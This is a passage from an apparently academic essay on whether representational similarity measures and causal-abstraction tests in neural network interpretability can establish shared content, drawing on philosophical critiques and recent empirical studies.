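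The evidence that different "species", meaning networks with different input encodings, represent colours alike is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs already had a correlation of nearly 1 before reaching the networks, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. In the second experiment, networks with the real and sequential encodings correlated at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this was probably because training was shorter. By their own criterion, though, these networks represented the samples quite differently while learning the same five colour names.

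The names also explain part of the agreement in the first experiment. A network that has to separate five colours will tend to place two reds closer together than a red and a blue, whatever it detects in the samples.

### Fodor and Lepore's rejoinder

Churchland called the experiments a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that they answered a different question. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

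1. Similarity is always similarity in some respect, so similarity of meaning depends on what the dimensions of the space mean.
2. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, not meanings.
3. A match between two neural spaces therefore doesn't show a match in meaning, unless someone supplies a further argument.

The first premise is Goodman's point about respects, which Fodor and Lepore apply to distances. Faces that are close together in a space of faces may look alike if one axis is nose width, but they may not if we replace that axis with the weight of the face's owner.

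Nose width and the activity of a neuron illustrate the second premise. A position on the nose-width axis represents a face as having a nose of a certain width, whereas a position on a neuron's axis only indicates how active the neuron is. We can't tell from that position what the activity means, if it means anything on its own.

Physicalism, the view that mental facts depend on physical ones, doesn't supply the missing argument. Fodor and Lepore grant it, but even a strong version implies only that brain states of the same kind have the same content. It doesn't follow that two states have the same content because they occupy corresponding positions in networks of different sizes.

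They also give a counterexample in which one person thinks of rocks only in terms of hardness, colour and weight. Another agrees about all three but also has a dimension for how animate things are, and believes rocks are livelier than turtles. The two people's concepts match on every shared dimension, yet we wouldn't say they have similar concepts of a rock.

This example counts against a method that compares only the shared dimensions, which is how Fodor and Lepore understood the proposal. But Laakso and Cottrell's measure uses distances across all the dimensions. If the test items included turtles and teapots as well as rocks, the second person's odd belief would change some of the distances and lower the correlation. The measure would miss the difference only if the items didn't vary in how animate that person takes them to be, as in a test on only pebbles. The argument's conclusion still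 stands, because a correlation between distances doesn't establish what either set of distances is about.

### Vehicle and content

The second premise relies on a distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the physical thing that does the representing, such as ink on a page or a pattern of activity. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, define the content as the vehicle's satisfaction conditions, which are roughly how things must be for the representation to be accurate. "It is raining" and "il pleut" are different vehicles with the same content. The printed word "pain" is the same vehicle in English and French but has different content, because in French it means bread.

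Activations are vehicles, so the distances between them are facts about vehicles. RSA and CKA use some information about the outside world, since they compare the activation a robin caused in one system with the activation a robin caused in the other. But a robin has many properties, and knowing that it caused the activation doesn't tell us which of them mattered.

### What could connect geometry to content

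One reply is that content consists only of the relations among representations. On this view, called holism, two systems with the same geometry have the same content by definition, so a holist can reject Fodor and Lepore's conclusion. The serious drawback is that relations alone don't seem to determine what a representation is about. An unlabelled map of three equally spaced towns fits any other three equally spaced towns just as well, and most people would say that something besides the spacing makes it a map of these three.

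By 1998, Churchland had revised his account so that the content of a point depends on both its position relative to other points and its causal relations to stable features of the environment, as quoted in Shea (2003), *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*. Fodor and Lepore also saw a difficulty with appealing to causal relations. If a dimension means "red" because red things activate it, the concept DOG could get its meaning from dogs in the same way, and its position in the space would not help determine its meaning.

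Shea answers by using position to identify the vehicles of content and causes to determine what they represent. Points that lie close together form a cluster, and the cluster, rather than the single neuron, is the vehicle. In NETtalk, a network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds, vowels and consonants formed separate clusters. A cluster's content is a property of its members that is relevant to what the network's outputs represent. Two networks with different numbers of neurons can have clusters with the same content, so the objection about dimensions no longer applies.

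This is a convincing defence of comparing networks of different sizes, but it doesn't show that geometry is sufficient for content. Shea says that Laakso and Cottrell's test can't compare the content of one cluster with that of another. It compares only how all the clusters in a layer are arranged.

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie hold that activations represent a domain because their arrangement resembles the arrangement of things in it, as distances on a map resemble distances between towns. Townsend tested this idea by training a wide range of small networks. Those that categorised colours developed consistent arrangements that matched human colour judgements. But networks could categorise faces accurately with different arrangements, some of which didn't follow any intuitive similarity between the faces. Resemblance therefore seems to explain the colour networks better than the face networks.

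Resemblance is also too common to determine content by itself, because an arrangement resembles every domain with the same structure. Mamak and Miłkowski also require that a system use the resemblance to prepare for action and be able to check its information, for example by comparing several sources. Some text-recognition programs do something similar when they guess an unreadable letter from the rest of the word. Mamak and Miłkowski accept that RSA alone can't fully describe such a mechanism.

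Systems can have the same activations but use them differently. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves that two tasks can produce identical activations yet require completely unrelated (perpendicular) changes to a network's output layer. RSA and CKA depend only on the activations, so they can't distinguish such tasks. The theorem is about learning rather than meaning, but it shows that we can't infer how a system uses its activations from their geometry alone.

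### Feathers and beaks

These accounts come apart in a hard case. Suppose one system has a single unit that responds to feathers and another has a single unit that responds to beaks. We test both on our six animals, each of which has both features or neither. An octopus, which has a beak, isn't in the test:

| Animal | Feather system | Beak system |
|---|---|---|
| Robin, eagle, penguin | 1 | 1 |
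| Bat, whale, trout | 0 | 0 |
| Octopus (not in the test) | 0 | 1 |

The six animals form 15 pairs. In both systems, the same six pairs have a distance of 0 and the same nine have a distance of 1. RSA and CKA are both 1.00, and the Procrustes distance is 0. No other measure based on these activations could distinguish the two systems, because the activations are identical.

Adding the octopus lowers RSA to 0.42 and CKA to 0.56, even though neither system has changed. The octopus also shows why it is natural to say that the contents differed all along. The beak system's activity is accurate about the octopus if it means "has a beak" but mistaken if it means "has feathers".

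A holist who considers only the six animals has to say that the systems have the same content. The holist would do better to count every possible animal, but then no experiment could establish that two geometries are the same, since every experiment uses a limited set of items.

Each system's activations fit the arrangement of the six animals by feathers exactly as well as their arrangement by beaks, so resemblance can't settle which property each system represents. How each system uses its unit might settle it. One system could use its unit to predict which animals stay warm, and the other to predict which can crack seeds. But if both units only feed into the answer "bird", their use doesn't distinguish them. We would then have to find out which property causes the activity, for instance by showing both systems a picture of a robin with its beak edited out.

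### High scores from a single pixel

Coincidences like the one between the invented feather and beak systems can also occur in trained networks, though they might seem unlikely given how many ways real pictures vary. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) produced them in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, beginning with a simple demonstration using two known functions. Under one function, the similarity of two inputs depended on the distance between them; under the other, it depended only on the angle. For a set of artificial "birds" and "bicycles", inputs that were far apart also differed in angle, so the two functions gave very similar geometries. For "dogs" and "aeroplanes" from the same population, the geometries had little in common.

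They then trained VGG-16 networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. They trained one on the ordinary photographs and others on copies with a single added pixel. The pixel's position gave away the category, because it was the same for every picture in a category and different for each category.

The networks trained with the pixel learned to rely completely on its position. They classified pictures perfectly when the pixel was there, but scored close to the 10% expected from guessing when it wasn't. The ordinary network did equally well with and without the pixel, so it was using what the pictures showed.

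The researchers varied the arrangement of the ten pixel positions. In one version, they matched the positions to the ordinary network's geometry, so that if that network placed cats near dogs, the pixel for cats was near the pixel for dogs. When both networks saw pictures with the pixel, their RSA score approached the ceiling, which is the score between two ordinarily trained networks. In the other versions, the distances between the pixels were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the ordinary network's distances, and the scores were much lower. Without the pixel, the scores were low in every version.

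The score fell when Dujmović and colleagues moved the pixels. They argue that it wouldn't have fallen if the high-scoring networks had represented the pictures alike and differed only in the last step, from representation to category. The networks in every version had learned to read a pixel, so a shared representation of the pictures should have raised the score in all of them.

Two further experiments used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. In the monkey experiment, a network that relied on a small coloured patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did. This again required placing the patches to fit the brain's geometry. In the human experiment, the researchers placed pixels according to how the six categories of picture were related, without using the brain's geometry. They put the pixels for living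 things close together, and within those, the pixels for faces close together. The network that relied on these pixels matched the recordings as well as one trained on natural images did. When the pixels were placed at random, the score was significantly lower.

The human result matters most in practice because ordinary sets of pictures have the same kind of hierarchy. Cats and dogs are alike in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three, so a system that tracks only texture could score as highly similar to one that tracks only shape. Mahner and colleagues found something like this without deliberately creating it. Their network and people often picked the same odd one out for different reasons.

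One weakness of the experiments with brain data is that the recordings came from earlier studies with unmodified pictures, so they include no responses to the patches or pixels the networks were using. The comparison between two networks doesn't have this problem, since both were given the same pictures.

Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from high RSA scores are probable as well as possible. Their experiments support the claim that such mistakes are possible and make it plausible that they happen, but give no estimate of how often. The researchers admit that they can't tell whether coincidental matches in geometry explain any published result, since that would require first finding the property responsible.

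One recommended method is to compare a system's distances with tables of distances built from explicit hypotheses, such as that the system responds to brightness. This is useful when the hypotheses predict different distances. For the six animals, a hypothesis based on feathers and one based on beaks predict the same distances, so we would still need the octopus, which has a beak but no feathers, to tell them apart.

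### The same distances with differently organised units

Two systems can also have the same geometry but divide the work differently among their units. Take the system from earlier with one unit for feathers and one for flying, and rotate it by 45 degrees:

| Animal | Original units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Penguin | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Bat | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
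| Trout | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The rotation keeps all the distances between animals the same, so RSA and CKA are still 1.00, but neither rotated unit stands for feathers or for flying.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, studied this difference in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. RSA compares the rows of a representation, which are items. The researchers also compared its columns, which are units. Two units are close together if they respond to the same digits in the same way. They then used Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is based on the pairing of two sets of points that best preserves the distances within each set. It can be used without knowing in advance which units in the two networks correspond.

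They trained 20 ordinary networks and 20 with an extra objective that pulled together units with the same preferred digit. In the second group, the 800 units they studied formed distinct clusters of specialists. The table shows how similar each group was to ordinary networks:

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect fit | 0.950 | 0.941 |
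| Organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant. Accuracy was also almost equal, at 98.6% for the ordinary networks and 98.3% for the clustered ones.

The drop in the last row is partly a check that the training worked, since the extra objective rewarded the clustering that the measure detects. The small changes in the other measures are more informative. Those measures also responded when the clustering objective was five times as strong, but much less than the score for the organisation of units. On a scale where the ordinary network scores 1 on every measure, RSA fell to 0.897 and CKA to 0.936, while the organisation score fell to 0.284.

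Bertram and colleagues argue that matching RSA or CKA scores therefore can't show that two networks use the same internal circuits. They are right, but their conclusion is about the vehicles of representation, not the content. Our rotated system contains the same information about feathers and flying as the original, and a later layer could use it in the same way. Two digit networks could likewise represent the same things about the digits even if only one has specialised units.

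To show a difference in content, we would want evidence that the networks respond to different properties of the digits, and there is only a hint of this. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8% and the clustered ones 28.2%. The difference was significant overall, but not at any single level of heavy blur. The extra objective also made the units' responses more selective, so the researchers can't attribute the gap to clustering alone.

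The networks that relied on a single pixel are much better evidence that content can differ when the distances match. Removing that pixel reduced their accuracy from perfect to chance but did not affect the ordinary network.

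## Testing what a feature does inside the model

A feature can be easy to read from a model's activations even if the model never uses it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a copy of a language model with one added neuron that is +1 when the subject of a sentence is feminine and −1 when it is masculine. The neuron has no outgoing connections. A probe can read the subject's gender perfectly from it, but the copy and the original produce the same output for every input because later layers never receive the neuron's value.

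The simplest way to test whether a model uses a feature is to remove the feature and see whether the model's answers change. But if the answers stay the same, another part of the network may have compensated, and if they get worse, the removal may have damaged something else. Giving the feature the value it has on another input is more informative, because the model should then give a particular new answer if the feature represents the intended concept.

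### How to swap a feature

A simple causal model abstracts a network if changing a variable in the causal model always has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network. This relation is called causal abstraction. The usual test for it is the interchange intervention:

1. Write the intended concept as a variable in a small causal model of the task.
2. Choose the part of the network that is supposed to hold this variable, such as a neuron, a direction or a latent.
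3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Run the network on the source and record the feature's value.
4. Run the network on the base, but replace the feature's value with the recorded one and let the later layers finish the computation.
5. Make the same swap in the causal model and check whether the two answers match.
6. Repeat this for many pairs. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy.

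*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this kind of test with addition. The sum 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 doesn't. If the causal model adds 17 and 25 but takes the carry from the other sum, it gets 32 instead of 42. The network passes this trial if replacing the feature's value with its value from 30 + 47 also makes the network answer 32.

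Swapping the component along a direction takes slightly more arithmetic. Suppose the base's activation is (2, 1), which has a component of 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the source's activation has a component of 5. The difference is 5 − 2 = 3, so we add 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base's activation and get (3.8, 3.4), which has a component of 5 along the direction and is otherwise unchanged.

Researchers rarely know the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one by adjusting a rotation of activation space until swapping activations along the chosen axes produces the predicted answers as often as possible. Like a probe, it needs labels, but it optimises the effect on the model's output instead of how accurately the concept can be read from the activations.

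### Thirty-six swaps between six animals

Suppose our model answers the question "does it have feathers?" by reading F alone, and the causal model says that an animal has feathers if and only if it is a bird. Six bases and six sources give 36 ordered pairs, including those that pair an animal with itself. The answer after a swap depends only on the source:

| Source | Answer predicted from BIRD | Model's answer | Matches |
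|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, eagle | yes | yes | 12 of 12 |
| Penguin | yes | no | 0 of 6 |
| Bat | no | yes | 0 of 6 |
| Whale, trout | no | no | 12 of 12 |

The accuracy is 24/36, or 0.67. For comparison, suppose another model answers correctly for all six animals without using F. Swapping F doesn't change that model's answer, so the answer matches the prediction whenever the base and the source are both birds or both not birds. That happens in 18 of the 36 pairs, so a feature with no effect scores 0.50.

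If we use only the robin, eagle, whale and trout as sources, the match is perfect. The results of causal tests therefore depend on which cases we choose, just as overlap scores do.

This problem gets worse if we discard every pair in which the model gets the base or the source wrong, which is a common precaution. Mueller and colleagues do this because they want to explain how the model reaches correct answers. Our model wrongly answers that penguins have no feathers and that bats do, so this rule would remove both animals. All 16 remaining pairs would match, and F would pass as a BIRD feature.

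### Which kinds of feature do best

Mueller and colleagues used interchange interventions to compare features found by different methods. The table shows results for three variables: the position of the correct option in multiple-choice science questions, the continent of a city, and the carry in two-digit addition. They tested the first two in Gemma-2 2B and the third in Llama-3.1 8B. Each entry gives the average accuracy across layers, with the best layer in brackets.

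| What the researchers swapped | Position | Continent | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 76% (88%) | 75% (85%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected neurons | 63% (80%) | 66% (71%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected directions of greatest variation | 64% (81%) | 63% (70%) | 37% (56%) |
| Selected autoencoder latents | 54% (70%) | 64% (72%) | 38% (55%) |
| The whole activation | 43% (74%) | 48% (62%) | 35% (45%) |

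DAS had an advantage because it learned its directions from the target causal model, while the other methods used that model only to choose from an existing list. Researchers train autoencoders because neurons seem to be poor units of analysis, so it is more surprising that autoencoder latents did no better overall than ordinary neurons.

Swapping the whole activation (the last row) works badly for a city's continent because it also transfers the country and the language, and half of the test questions are about something that should stay the same. But for the final answer to the science questions, it reached 100% at the best layer in both models. Once a layer contains the answer, copying the entire layer copies the answer too. A perfect score for a variable close to the output therefore doesn't show that a method has isolated a feature.

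Others have since improved on some of these results. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that one team made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear features. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes features based on the local geometry of activation space. These features consistently beat those from other methods that learn features without a causal model, and were often competitive with DAS. The paper took the competing methods' scores from the original benchmark instead of rerunning the methods.

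### What happens if any mapping is allowed

The success of non-linear features raises the question of how complicated a mapping between a network and a causal model may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit, causal abstraction becomes trivial. Any algorithm for a task then abstracts any network that meets five conditions:

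- It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with all texts or all digital images of a given size.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

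These conditions are fairly weak. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the second condition when their weights are still random.

The proof hides a lookup table in the mapping. Suppose the mapping translates the robin's activation into the code (1, 1), the eagle's into (2, 2), and so on up to (6, 6) for the trout. The first number plays the role of BIRD, with 1 to 3 standing for the birds. If we put the trout's first number into the robin's code, we get (6, 1), which no animal produces. The mapping can therefore translate (6, 1) back into any activation that isn't already in use. BIRD predicts the answer "no", so we choose an activation for which the model answers "no".

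We can do this for all 30 pairs of different animals. In the other six pairs, an animal swaps with itself, so the mapping has to return the original activation. The model is right about four of these animals and wrong about the penguin and the bat. The accuracy therefore rises from 24/36 to 34/36 (0.94), although the model still uses only F to answer. If the model were right about all six animals, the accuracy would be 1.00, which is why the theorem needs the last condition.

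The general proof extends this to infinite lists of inputs and to algorithms with many variables. There are always enough unused activations because there are more real numbers than inputs. The variable doesn't have to be sensible either, as long as the algorithm's final answers are correct. For example, an algorithm could begin by computing whether an animal belongs to the set of robin, whale and trout.

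### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

A mapping can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such mappings. They used reversible neural networks, which can translate an activation into a code and back.

In one experiment, small networks had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, answering "yes" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the variables for the two comparisons became much harder to find in the third layer. With non-linear mappings, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Even networks with random weights reached more than 80%.

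A second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. The task was to name the person who receives something, as in a sentence where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear mappings aligned untrained models of every size perfectly with this algorithm. They could also align the two smallest models, which never learned the task, though less accurately after full training.

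These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. The mapping must have supplied some of the ability. However, the method failed for an algorithm that copies the first object in the comparison task. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping, probably because the mapping networks were too small.

### Newman's objection to Russell

The mathematician Max Newman made a similar point about scientific knowledge in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that, beyond our own perceptions, we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things. Newman replied that if we knew only this structure, we would know little more than how many things there are.

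For example, suppose someone claims that six unknown objects are related in some way that forms a ring, so that each has two neighbours. This is true of any six objects, because we can number them 1 to 6 and call two objects neighbours if their numbers are consecutive, with 6 next to 1. We therefore learn only that there are six objects. We would learn more if the person specified the relation, such as sitting next to each other at a table. Russell accepted the objection.

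The claim that some mapping gives this network the structure of this algorithm has the same weakness as the claim that some relation gives these objects the structure of a ring. Given the other conditions of the theorem, we learn little more from it than that the network is large enough and gets the answers right. Interchange interventions are still useful, because the claim becomes informative once we specify the mapping. For example, F failed 12 of the 36 swaps when we read it without any translation.

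Hilary Putnam and John Searle similarly argued that if a system implements a program whenever some mapping connects their states, then almost any physical object implements almost any program. David Chalmers responded that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of the original argument, because interchange interventions already test causal relations. Chalmers's requirement isn't enough if we can divide the system into parts however we like.

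### Limiting the mapping

The most common response is to allow only linear mappings, which researchers already use as one standard for comparing whole representations. Some evidence supports this choice. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the naming task only after about 3,000 training steps. A complex non-linear mapping scored almost perfectly from the start of training, while the accuracy of a linear one rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

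Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit they can't justify the preference formally. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may also have learned part of the task. A linear mapping could also miss real features. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites work in which small networks trained to repeat a sequence stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a distance along that direction, so two symbols at different positions could lie along the same line.

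Another option is to penalise complexity, so that a simple mapping with a slightly lower score can beat a complicated one. Researchers use selectivity to judge probes in a similar way. A complexity penalty would help in interpreting the Pythia results, where simpler non-linear mappings also reached perfect accuracy later in training. Researchers can learn something about the model from how much complexity a match requires, even when the best possible score is uninformative. But nobody has a principled way to trade complexity against accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled the same question for probes.

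The third proposal is to require that a mapping work on new inputs. The lookup table for our six animals has no entry for an ostrich, so we have no reason to expect it to give the right answer for one. When Sutter and colleagues tested their mappings for the naming task on names that hadn't appeared in training, accuracy was low.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defends a version of this view. It accepts that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some mapping can match to it, since each mapping allows someone to control the network. But it denies that every such match explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should help predict what the network will do in new cases. It cites evidence that features found with linear mappings can help make such predictions, for example when the currency is changed in a question about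 whether a price falls within a range.

This is the most convincing of the three responses because it gives a reason for the restriction, but it doesn't specify which new inputs to use. In the main experiments, the non-linear mappings for untrained models also worked on unseen test examples, as long as they resembled the training data. Testing F on more sparrows would be uninformative for the same reason.

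### Can swapping a direction create the effect it measures?

Even when a simple direction passes a causal test, the result can be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, shows how this can happen in subspace patching, where researchers swap the part of an activation that lies along one or more directions.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for birds and −1 for other animals, but later layers ignore it. The second can change the answer about feathers if it becomes positive or negative, but it is 0 for every animal. The model normally answers using information from elsewhere. Now swap the direction halfway between the two units, (0.71, 0.71), from the robin into the trout:

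| Activation | First unit (ignored) | Second unit (affects the answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0 |
| Trout before the swap | −1 | 0 |
| Trout after the swap | 0 | 1 |

The swap makes the second unit positive, so the model answers that the trout has feathers. Swapping either unit alone would have had no effect. The chosen direction combines the first unit, which carries information about birds, with the second, which can affect the answer, creating a connection that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

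Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the technical definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept. A real feature's direction may lie partly in a region that later layers ignore, so a swap that changes that region isn't necessarily misleading. They also argued that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues, who also included Geiger, had trained and evaluated their directions.

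The objection is right about the definition, but the direction in the example is still flawed. The second unit never varies on ordinary inputs, so the model can't be using it to tell birds from fish. Unusual activations alone don't show that a direction has this problem, though. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common methods, including DAS and swaps of autoencoder latents, all push activations outside their normal range, though some of these changes may be harmless.

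### Connecting two unrelated features

*Parasite Features* extends the problem to directions that the model does use, but for different purposes. English speakers write "the man is" and "the woman is", so the gender of a subject shouldn't affect whether the verb is singular or plural. The researchers looked for a feature in Pythia-1b that would make masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". They found a linear mapping under which swapping one coordinate strongly produced this effect. The mapping used one direction to detect gender and another to control the verb.

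They also proved that such a mapping exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. Using rotations reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. With two perpendicular directions, a swap along a single rotated axis can transfer at most half of the difference in the first direction to the second, as it did with the trout, while a general linear mapping can magnify the difference as much as needed.

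Nobody would believe that English verbs agree with gender, so that example is harmless. The carry in addition is more worrying because a model could plausibly have a feature for it. Mueller and colleagues had used rotations to look for one in Llama-3.1 8B and found only weak signs. *Parasite Features* succeeded by adding a linear transformation of only two coordinates, and this result might have been mistaken for the discovery of a carry feature.

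Further tests suggested the opposite. Sums that require a carry differed from others along one direction, but the answer changed along a perpendicular one. The same information about carrying could also shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which carrying never does. Removing both dimensions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The researchers acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss, and the model might still store the carry in a non-linear form.

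For comparison, they applied the same kind of mapping to the ordinary rule that singular subjects take singular verbs. For that rule, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also changed the verb, and the sentences already lay in the regions that produced the right verb forms.

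## What could justify one choice of features over another

Every comparison so far has depended on a choice, whether of properties, weights, test items or the mappings that a causal test allows. It is tempting to conclude that the results are arbitrary, but this runs together three different claims:

- **Relativity:** how similar two things are depends on which features count and how much.
- **Arbitrariness:** people who choose the features have no reason for their choice.
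- **Parity:** no choice of features is better than any other.

The ugly duckling theorem supports the claim that similarity is relative to the choice of features, but that claim doesn't imply the other two. Speed is also relative. A suitcase on a plane may be moving at zero kilometres an hour relative to the cabin and 900 relative to the ground, but anyone who wants to know when it will reach Rome has a good reason to use its speed relative to the ground.

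Arbitrariness also differs from parity. Someone who picks feathers over flight by tossing a coin has chosen arbitrarily, even though feathers are the better guide to which of our six animals lay hard-shelled eggs. Feathers give the right answer for all six, and flight for only four. Conversely, neither side of the road is better in itself to drive on, but a driver in London has an excellent reason to choose the left.

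To reject arbitrariness and parity for a similarity score, we need a reason, independent of the score, for counting some features and ignoring others. We can call this reason a grounding. Lewis's natural properties would provide one if we could identify them, and the measured formants provided one in the vowel study. Most concepts have no measured reference like this. Researchers have instead appealed to a model's behaviour, to changes that don't affect its output, and to features that separate models share. Another possible grounding is the purpose of the person making the comparison.

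### Effects on behaviour

If a measure is meant to tell us whether two networks work alike, it should respond to changes that affect what they do and ignore changes that don't. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Collect representations that differ in some way, such as the layer they come from or the random seed used in training.
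2. Score each one on an ability, such as how accurately a linear probe can use it to tell positive sentences from negative ones.
3. Take the best-scoring representation as a reference. For every other one, record how far its ability falls below the reference and how far away the similarity measure places it.
4. Correlate the two rankings. A good measure places representations further away when their abilities differ more.

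They compared Procrustes, CKA and a version of CCA that gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the representation. The table shows their main results for BERT, an early language model:

| What varied | Ability | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed | Judging sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Number of deleted directions and seed | Judging sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
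| Seed for the last stage of training | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds for both stages | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds for both stages | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was the most consistent measure, although none was best in every test. CKA did worst when the researchers deleted directions, starting with those along which the representations varied least. In BERT's last layer, they had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA showed a larger difference than it did between two networks with different random seeds. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

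The third row is more surprising because distances computed from activations on ordinary sentences partly predicted how the models would differ on sentence pairs designed to mislead them. But all three measures did badly in the last two rows, and Ding and colleagues offered those cases as a challenge for future measures.

This procedure treats two networks with the same accuracy as equivalent, even if they fail on different items. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of 19 vision models, for 20 sets of pictures, and checked whether pairs of models gave the same answers and made the same mistakes. The average correlation between similarity scores and this agreement was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for a method that uses linear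 regression to predict one model's activations from another's, and 0.22 for CCA.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) point out in *Contravariance Theory* that some of the 19 models were untrained, so a measure could do well partly by separating trained models from untrained ones. They predict that regression would beat RSA and CKA if all the models were good at a hard task, but haven't tested this.

Other tests use different evidence of function. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* removes groups of units and measures how the network's performance changes. *ReSi* (2024) bases some tests on how researchers designed the models rather than on what the models predict.

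In all these tests, someone still has to choose the behaviour. For our two systems that differ only in the size of the feather coordinate, a test with linear probes would favour CCA, and a test of generalising to nearest neighbours would favour CKA. Ding and colleagues recommend building many benchmarks, and a measure that does well on a wide range of them is a safer choice. But the result still depends on which behaviours are chosen, even if the list is longer.

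Matching behaviour also can't be the only requirement. Bo and colleagues point out that two networks can reach the same answers by different methods. A measure that tracked behaviour perfectly would therefore be useless for finding out which method a network uses.

### Identifiability

We could consider the probability a model gives to every possible output for every input (its whole output distribution) instead of choosing particular behaviours. Some internal changes leave all these probabilities the same. Identifiability theory is the study of which changes do this, and it suggests that a similarity measure should ignore exactly those changes and respond to all others.

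*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) applies this to models that compute output probabilities from a final activation and a set of output vectors, like the language models that Park and colleagues studied. As we saw, an invertible matrix can transform the activations without changing these probabilities, as long as the output vectors change to compensate. Earlier work had also proved the converse, that if two such models have identical output distributions, their final activations must be invertible linear transformations of each other, provided that the activations and output vectors vary in every dimension.

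This gives a principled reason to ignore invertible linear changes, because they don't change what the model computes. But two trained models never have exactly the same output distribution, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that a near match doesn't guarantee that their representations are even approximately related by a linear change.

We can see why by placing four animals at the points of a compass. Suppose two models name the animal in a picture. Each animal's activation has length 1, and the output vector for its name points in the same direction:

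| Model | East | North | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Robin | Penguin | Trout | Bat |
| Second | Robin | Trout | Penguin | Bat |

No linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. Linear transformations keep opposite points opposite, but the robin is opposite the trout in the first model and opposite the penguin in the second.

Lengthening the output vectors in both models brings their output distributions closer together. At length 3, each model gives the right name a probability of 91%, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is 0.13. At length 12, both models give the right name a probability of almost 100%, and the divergence is 0.00007. The least likely wrong name still differs between the models, but this hardly affects the divergence because all the wrong names now have tiny probabilities. The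 activations don't change, so the CCA score between them stays at 0.50.

The theorem generalises this construction to make the divergence as small as we like. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the CCA score stayed at or below 0.001.

Something similar happened with image classifiers that had two-dimensional activations. One classifier placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but their CCA score was only 0.55. This is good evidence that equally successful models can arrange classes differently, but weaker evidence that models with near-identical outputs can, since the divergence between the two classifiers' outputs was about 1.1.

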